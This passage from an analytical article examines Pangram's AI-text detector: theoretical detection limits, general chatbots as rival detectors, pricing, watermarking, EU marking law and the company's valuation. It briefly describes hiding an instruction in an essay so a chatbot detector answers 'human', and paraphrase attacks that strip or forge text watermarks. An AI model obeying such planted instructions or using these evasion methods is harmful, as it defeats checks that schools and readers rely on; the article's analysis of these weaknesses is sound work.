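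Pangram advises against acting on a score alone. Emi and Spero gave that warning in 2024, and Pangram's blog promotes a "mosaic approach" that combines detection with other evidence. But Spero's public claim about *Shy Girl* invited people to judge a named author by a scan.

The result can also depend on how much of the text is scanned. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer describes a 300-word passage that scored 100% AI, although the full 5,000-word essay scored 100% human. The writer denied using AI. An accuser who tries enough excerpts may find one that Pangram flags, so an accusation should include a scan of the complete text and state the detector's version.

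The most useful other evidence is usually a record of how the author worked. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* recommends successive drafts, records of sources and logs of any exchanges with a chatbot, but warns that such records are always partial and should not become compulsory surveillance. The Commonwealth Foundation relied on such records to clear its winners. An author who writes on paper, or who saves each new draft over the last, may have little to show, so a publisher shouldn't treat missing drafts as an admission of AI use.

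## Newer models, cheaper rivals and the value of the company

Pangram's investors need customers to still be paying for its detector several years from now. Customers could stop paying if AI writing becomes so much like human writing that no detector can tell them apart, or if a competitor can do it more cheaply.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector, however it works. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI text. For any set E of texts, take the probability that an AI text belongs to E and the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest gap between the two that any choice of E can produce:

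TV = max over E of |P(AI text is in E) − P(human text is in E)|

The TV is 0 if people and AI produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. Suppose only four texts, A to D, were possible. People write them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and AI with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The gap is largest for C and D together, which make up 70% of AI texts and 30% of human ones, so the TV is 0.4.

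The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so the gap between its catch rate and its false positive rate can't be larger than the TV:

catch rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Adding up this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the highest possible area under the ROC curve (AUROC):

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.5 this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, and at 0.9 it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995.

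| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text caught at 1% false positives | Most AI text caught at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.99995 | 100% | 99% |

At a TV that allows an AUROC of up to 0.995, even the best detector misses 9% of AI texts if it may wrongly flag only 1% of human ones. Sadasivan and colleagues make the same point about plagiarism checks, where a school needs a TV above 0.89 to catch more than 90% of AI essays while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of human ones.

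### More text makes detection easier

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this limit is for a single sample. If a detector sees n independent samples from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections grows quickly towards 1:

TV after n samples ≈ 1 − exp(−nC)

C is the Chernoff information, a measure of how different the two distributions are, and it is above zero unless they are identical. The number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC grows in proportion to

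(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC)).

For an AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives about 230 samples if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is 0.1 for a single sample, and about 9 if it is 0.5. These are not exact sample sizes, because the formula leaves out a constant factor, but they show how steeply the number of samples needed rises as AI writing gets closer to human writing.

Suppose that 55% of AI sentences have some feature and only 45% of human sentences do, which is a total variation distance of 0.1. A detector that judges from one sentence is wrong 45% of the time. If it counts the feature across 100 independent sentences and follows the majority, it is wrong about 16% of the time. With 500 sentences its error rate is about 1.2%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%.

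*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, agrees with Chakraborty and colleagues. It calls the earlier conclusion pessimistic for ignoring the length of a text and the possibility of collecting several texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues' reply works best for their own example, a social media account with a long history of posts. A teacher often has one essay of a few hundred words, and its sentences are far from independent because they share a topic and an author. The reply extends its result to dependent samples, but each extra sentence then generally adds less information.

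Another problem is that the theory compares AI writing with human writing in general, but a detector has to classify one person's writing. If someone naturally uses the feature in 55% of their sentences, a longer sample only raises the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. Longer samples therefore don't fix the errors concentrated among authors who write like a chatbot.

### Is AI writing getting closer to human writing?

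The theorem describes what happens if the TV is small, but doesn't show that it is small. Nobody can calculate the TV directly for real writing because there are far too many possible texts, but a detector's results set a minimum. If a detector catches a share c of AI texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the TV between those two collections must be at least c − f.

Ignoring sampling error, version 4's published error rates imply a TV of at least 0.9966 on the texts Pangram used. Some of that distance may come from differences in subject or format, since the human texts were web pages. In Epoch AI's test, where chatbots imitated particular authors, Pangram's results imply a TV of at least about 0.9. Pangram caught 17 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, so the minimum for those is only about 0.5. These are minimums, so a poor result for Pangram doesn't rule out a better detector.

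Sadasivan and colleagues' pessimism also depends on the assumption that more advanced models have a smaller total variation distance from human text. They tested this in a toy language with texts three tokens long, where larger networks copied the true distribution more closely. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with real web text, after sorting all tokens into five groups to make the calculation manageable, and the distance was smaller for larger models.

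Neither test provides much evidence about the chatbots of 2026. Sorting tokens into five groups hides most differences between texts, so the GPT-2 test measured only part of the distance. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue web text. Developers train modern chatbots further to be helpful and polite, which tends to give each a recognisable style. A more capable model could imitate people better if asked and still sound like a chatbot by default.

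Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5's word choice is closer to human writing than Opus 5's was, while GPT models have been moving further from it. These opposite trends suggest that how closely a model's word choice matches human writing depends on how developers train the model as well as on how capable it is. Detectors can also use clues other than word frequencies.

### Pangram's record on new models

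In May, Pangram acknowledged that for several weeks its detector had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It said that version 3.3 improved threefold on text from GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold on text from Claude Opus 4.7. The announcement did not include the starting rates, so if "threefold" refers to misses, the miss rate could have fallen from 60% to 20% or from 3% to 1%.

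Pangram later reported that version 4 missed newer models' text no more often than older models', but that result doesn't cover the weeks between a model's release and Pangram's next update. Andreessen Horowitz cites a figure for that period, 99.6% on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but gives no details of the test. The figure is weaker evidence if it comes from 250 texts than if it comes from 10,000. It also depends on whether the prompts were plain requests or attempts at disguise, since Pangram caught every plainly requested text in Epoch AI's test but missed a tenth of the imitations. If the figure holds up, Pangram has improved greatly since the spring, when an older version classified most of GPT-5.4's abstracts as human writing.

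Pangram has many models to keep up with. *Frontier models need only one text*, by Desai and colleagues, includes texts from 34 models by 11 developers, and 24 of those models came out in the first ten months of 2026. The paper covers only a selection of models.

But many of the new models resemble older ones, which makes Pangram's task easier. Desai and colleagues showed three leading chatbots texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and asked who had written them. The chatbots answered Claude at least 89% of the time. The researchers think the likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's output. A detector that already recognises Claude may therefore recognise an imitator as soon as it is released.

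### Chatbots that detect AI writing

The main technical threat to Pangram may be the chatbots themselves. Desai and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could detect AI text without special training. They gave each model a single document and a fixed prompt, with no examples or web access, and asked it to estimate how much of the prose came from AI and, separately, how much of the ideas did.

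The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. On the three kinds of document for which the researchers scored Pangram, it classified the prose correctly 98% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% for the best general models.

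They ran more models on a smaller sample of 860 documents. The table shows how often each judged the prose correctly.

| Detector | Fully human | AI ideas, human prose | Fully AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 96% | 98.6% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96% | 96.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 98.7% | 76% | 95.1% |
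| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 85.6% | 56% | 89.5% |

The top four rows differ by only a few documents, so their order means little. The open-weight models, which a school could run on its own computers without sending essays to an AI company, are clearly worse. DeepSeek's model wrongly flagged about one in seven human documents.

Two years earlier this approach hardly worked. On the same sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged 55% of the prose correctly, and GPT-5.2, from 2025, judged 75% correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%, including documents in which AI had rewritten or polished human text. Across 61 models, the correlation between accuracy and general capability was 0.94. AI developers may therefore keep making their models better detectors without trying to.

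Most of the 24 collections are public, so some of the documents may have been in the general models' training data. On 200 newer stories their accuracy was at most 3.4% lower, so memorization explains little of the result. Newer news articles raise more doubt, because the general models flagged as AI-written between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written. Nobody knows whether people wrote these articles, but if they did, a 5% false positive rate would be far too high for a school.

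Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists an earlier test, *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?*, which is dated 30 September 2026 and came from outside Pangram's circle. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the tendency in AI research for general methods with more computing power to overtake specialised ones. According to Desai and colleagues, the test found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors. That makes it harder to dismiss their own paper as one laboratory's result or to attribute its findings to the involvement of Pangram's co-founder.

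### Reasons for a verdict

General models can also explain their verdicts, which Pangram doesn't do in the same way. They quote the passages they relied on and explain why each suggests a human or a chatbot author. They might cite heavily hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, or a story that states its moral as a sign of AI ideas. A teacher could discuss such an explanation with a student more easily than a score.

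But a model's plausible explanation for a verdict may not be what caused it. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots. When it made this argument about AI prose based on a person's ideas, it judged the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 80% otherwise. Yet replacing every year with 2026 in 190 documents changed at most four of its verdicts on either question, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. The dates apparently seldom determined its verdicts.

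The same models can often tell which company's AI wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of texts by the other eight developers' models. Some can also identify a human author. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind about 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference.

This ability depends on having seen plenty of the person's writing, so it would rarely help a teacher decide whether a first-year student wrote an essay. It also creates a privacy risk, since an editor who asks a chatbot to check an anonymous submission could learn who wrote it.

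### $27 or $376

Desai and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. The second figure is based on Pangram's standard price for automated access, five cents per 100 words, and an average document length of 751 words. Pangram would have to cut that price by 93% to match GPT-6.1 Sol.

The 0.01% false positive rate is Gemini 4 Carbon's, not GPT-6.1 Sol's. A school that wants the low price and that error rate needs evidence that one model offers both.

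The comparison also uses list prices. Organisations that scan millions of posts usually negotiate discounts, and AI developers commonly charge less for work that doesn't need an immediate answer. Pangram could probably cut its price a lot, because its detector labels a text directly, while a general model has to write out its observations first. If so, the $376 is mostly margin, and competition would reduce Pangram's profits before it threatened the company's survival.

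The extra writing also takes a few more seconds. That hardly matters to an editor checking one suspicious manuscript, but it might matter to a platform that checks every comment as it appears.

Consistency may matter more than speed, because a student who appeals will want the same text to get the same result. In the experiment with dates, repeating the prompt changed some of the verdicts. A fixed classifier should return nearly the same answer each time, although Pangram's labels can change with the surrounding text or a new version. A general model also reads instructions, so a student might hide a sentence in an essay telling it to answer "human". That wouldn't work on Pangram's classifier, because it doesn't take instructions.

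Individual subscribers have the least reason to stay. They supplied most of Pangram's revenue in mid-2026, and many of them probably pay for a chatbot already. Desai and colleagues have published their prompt, so anyone can paste it into a chatbot with the text they want to check. Universities and publishers are likely to be more loyal because they also pay for integration with their own systems, a fixed procedure and support when someone disputes a verdict.

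### GPTZero and Turnitin

Pangram's established competitors are also close behind, or ahead of it with some customers. GPTZero did about as well as Pangram in Epoch AI's test in June, although Pangram had been well ahead in the 2025 comparison by economists at Chicago Booth. The two tests used different material, so Pangram's lead has either shrunk or depends on the kind of text.

Turnitin's advantage is that many universities already use it to check for plagiarism, so AI detection can come with software their staff know. By Emi's 2025 figures, Turnitin's false positive rate is about 50 times the rate Pangram advertises, but a university that treats flags only as a reason to look at drafts might accept this to avoid buying a second product.

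### Watermarks and the law on marking

AI developers could reduce the need for Pangram by making their models' text recognisable. CJR reported in August that Anthropic's Claude now adds a watermark to the text it generates.

In a well-known design described by Sadasivan and colleagues, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and the model favours the green ones. Someone who knows the rule can count the green words in a text. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-word human text should contain about 100 green words, give or take seven. The chance of finding 140 by luck is below one in ten million. Claude's watermark may work differently, but watermarks with a secret key generally have an advantage over Pangram, because their false positive rate follows largely from the mathematics and doesn't have to be estimated from samples of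 human writing.

However, rewriting can remove a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues had another AI model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of these passages that the watermark detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. They also showed that an attacker can learn the watermark's pattern and write text that carries a false watermark, which could be used to frame someone.

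A watermark also helps only people who can check for it. *Detection rates In full* (2026), by Opace, which offers its own watermark scanner, notes that Anthropic's keys are private. If Anthropic let anyone check for its watermark, schools could identify unedited Claude text for free, with hardly any false accusations. They would then need Pangram only for text from models that add no watermark and for edited or disguised text, where it makes most of its mistakes.

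European law pushes developers in the same direction. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market.

The rule exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, so an essay polished with AI may carry no mark. Publishers must also disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An op-ed that a chatbot helped to edit would therefore usually need no label in Europe, and readers who wanted to know whether AI was used would still need a detector.

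### What a $250 million valuation requires

Pangram has not published its revenue, so outsiders can only estimate it from the reported valuation of $250 million. Investors often value young software companies at a multiple of annual revenue. The table uses ten times revenue, a fairly ordinary price for a growing company, and 25 times, which assumes very fast growth. The last three columns show what Pangram would need to earn that revenue from a single source.

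| Multiple | Annual revenue needed | Subscribers at $20 a month | Documents at $376 per 1,000 | Documents at $27 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25 million | 104,000 | 66 million | 926 million |
| 25 | $10 million | 42,000 | 27 million | 370 million |

Pangram had 120,000 monthly users in June, including people who paid nothing. For a valuation of ten times revenue, about 87% of them would have had to subscribe, which is very unlikely. At 25 times revenue, 35% would have been enough, still a high share for a product with a free version. The company has grown since then and also sells to organisations, so its revenue may be closer to the required level than the June user count indicates. A price war would be a danger. If Pangram had to match GPT-6.1 Sol's price, it would need to scan about 14 times as many documents to earn the same revenue, as the last column shows.

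Venture capital firms can lose only what they invest, so a deal can make sense for them even if the most likely outcome is bad. Ignoring later dilution and the years of waiting, a 5% chance that Pangram becomes worth $5 billion justifies a valuation of $250 million, even if the company is worth nothing otherwise.

Andreessen Horowitz bases its argument for such an outcome on demand. Heer quotes the firm describing a world in which AI can generate any content without limit, where it expects proof of human input to become essential. The rapid spread of AI text across the web strongly supports the first part of this argument, but the second is weaker because people who want proof of human authorship could get it from a chatbot, a watermark or an author's drafts. Pangram's move into images and video gives it another chance, since Desai and colleagues tested general models only on text.

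### Investors on both sides

Heer objects to investors who profit from both AI and its remedy because they helped build the world that Andreessen Horowitz describes. He sees this as a sign of how concentrated power is in Silicon Valley.

Andreessen Horowitz's other deals support his view. The firm says it led the Series B of Gamma, whose software generates presentation slides. It also announced that it led a $55 million round, larger than Pangram's, for Town, which makes personal AI assistants that the firm expects to take over "more and more of your actual work".

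Owning shares in both AI developers and a detector is a sensible hedge for the investors, and it doesn't make the detector less accurate or its errors more harmful. It would also be hard to raise $50 million from large technology investors with no stake in AI. The stronger form of Heer's complaint is that schools and readers have to pay for protection from a flood of text they didn't create, while the investors collect from both sides. A legal duty on AI developers to mark their output would shift more of that cost to the companies that produce the text, and investors who own a paid detector have less reason to want that duty to work well.

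A narrower risk is that investors could press Pangram to flag less text from AI companies they also have stakes in. No evidence of this has emerged, and outsiders can check for it by comparing Pangram's miss rates across AI developers. Menlo, for example, has a stake in Anthropic, which makes Claude. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 5% of the imitations by Claude and 5% of those by GPT-5.5.
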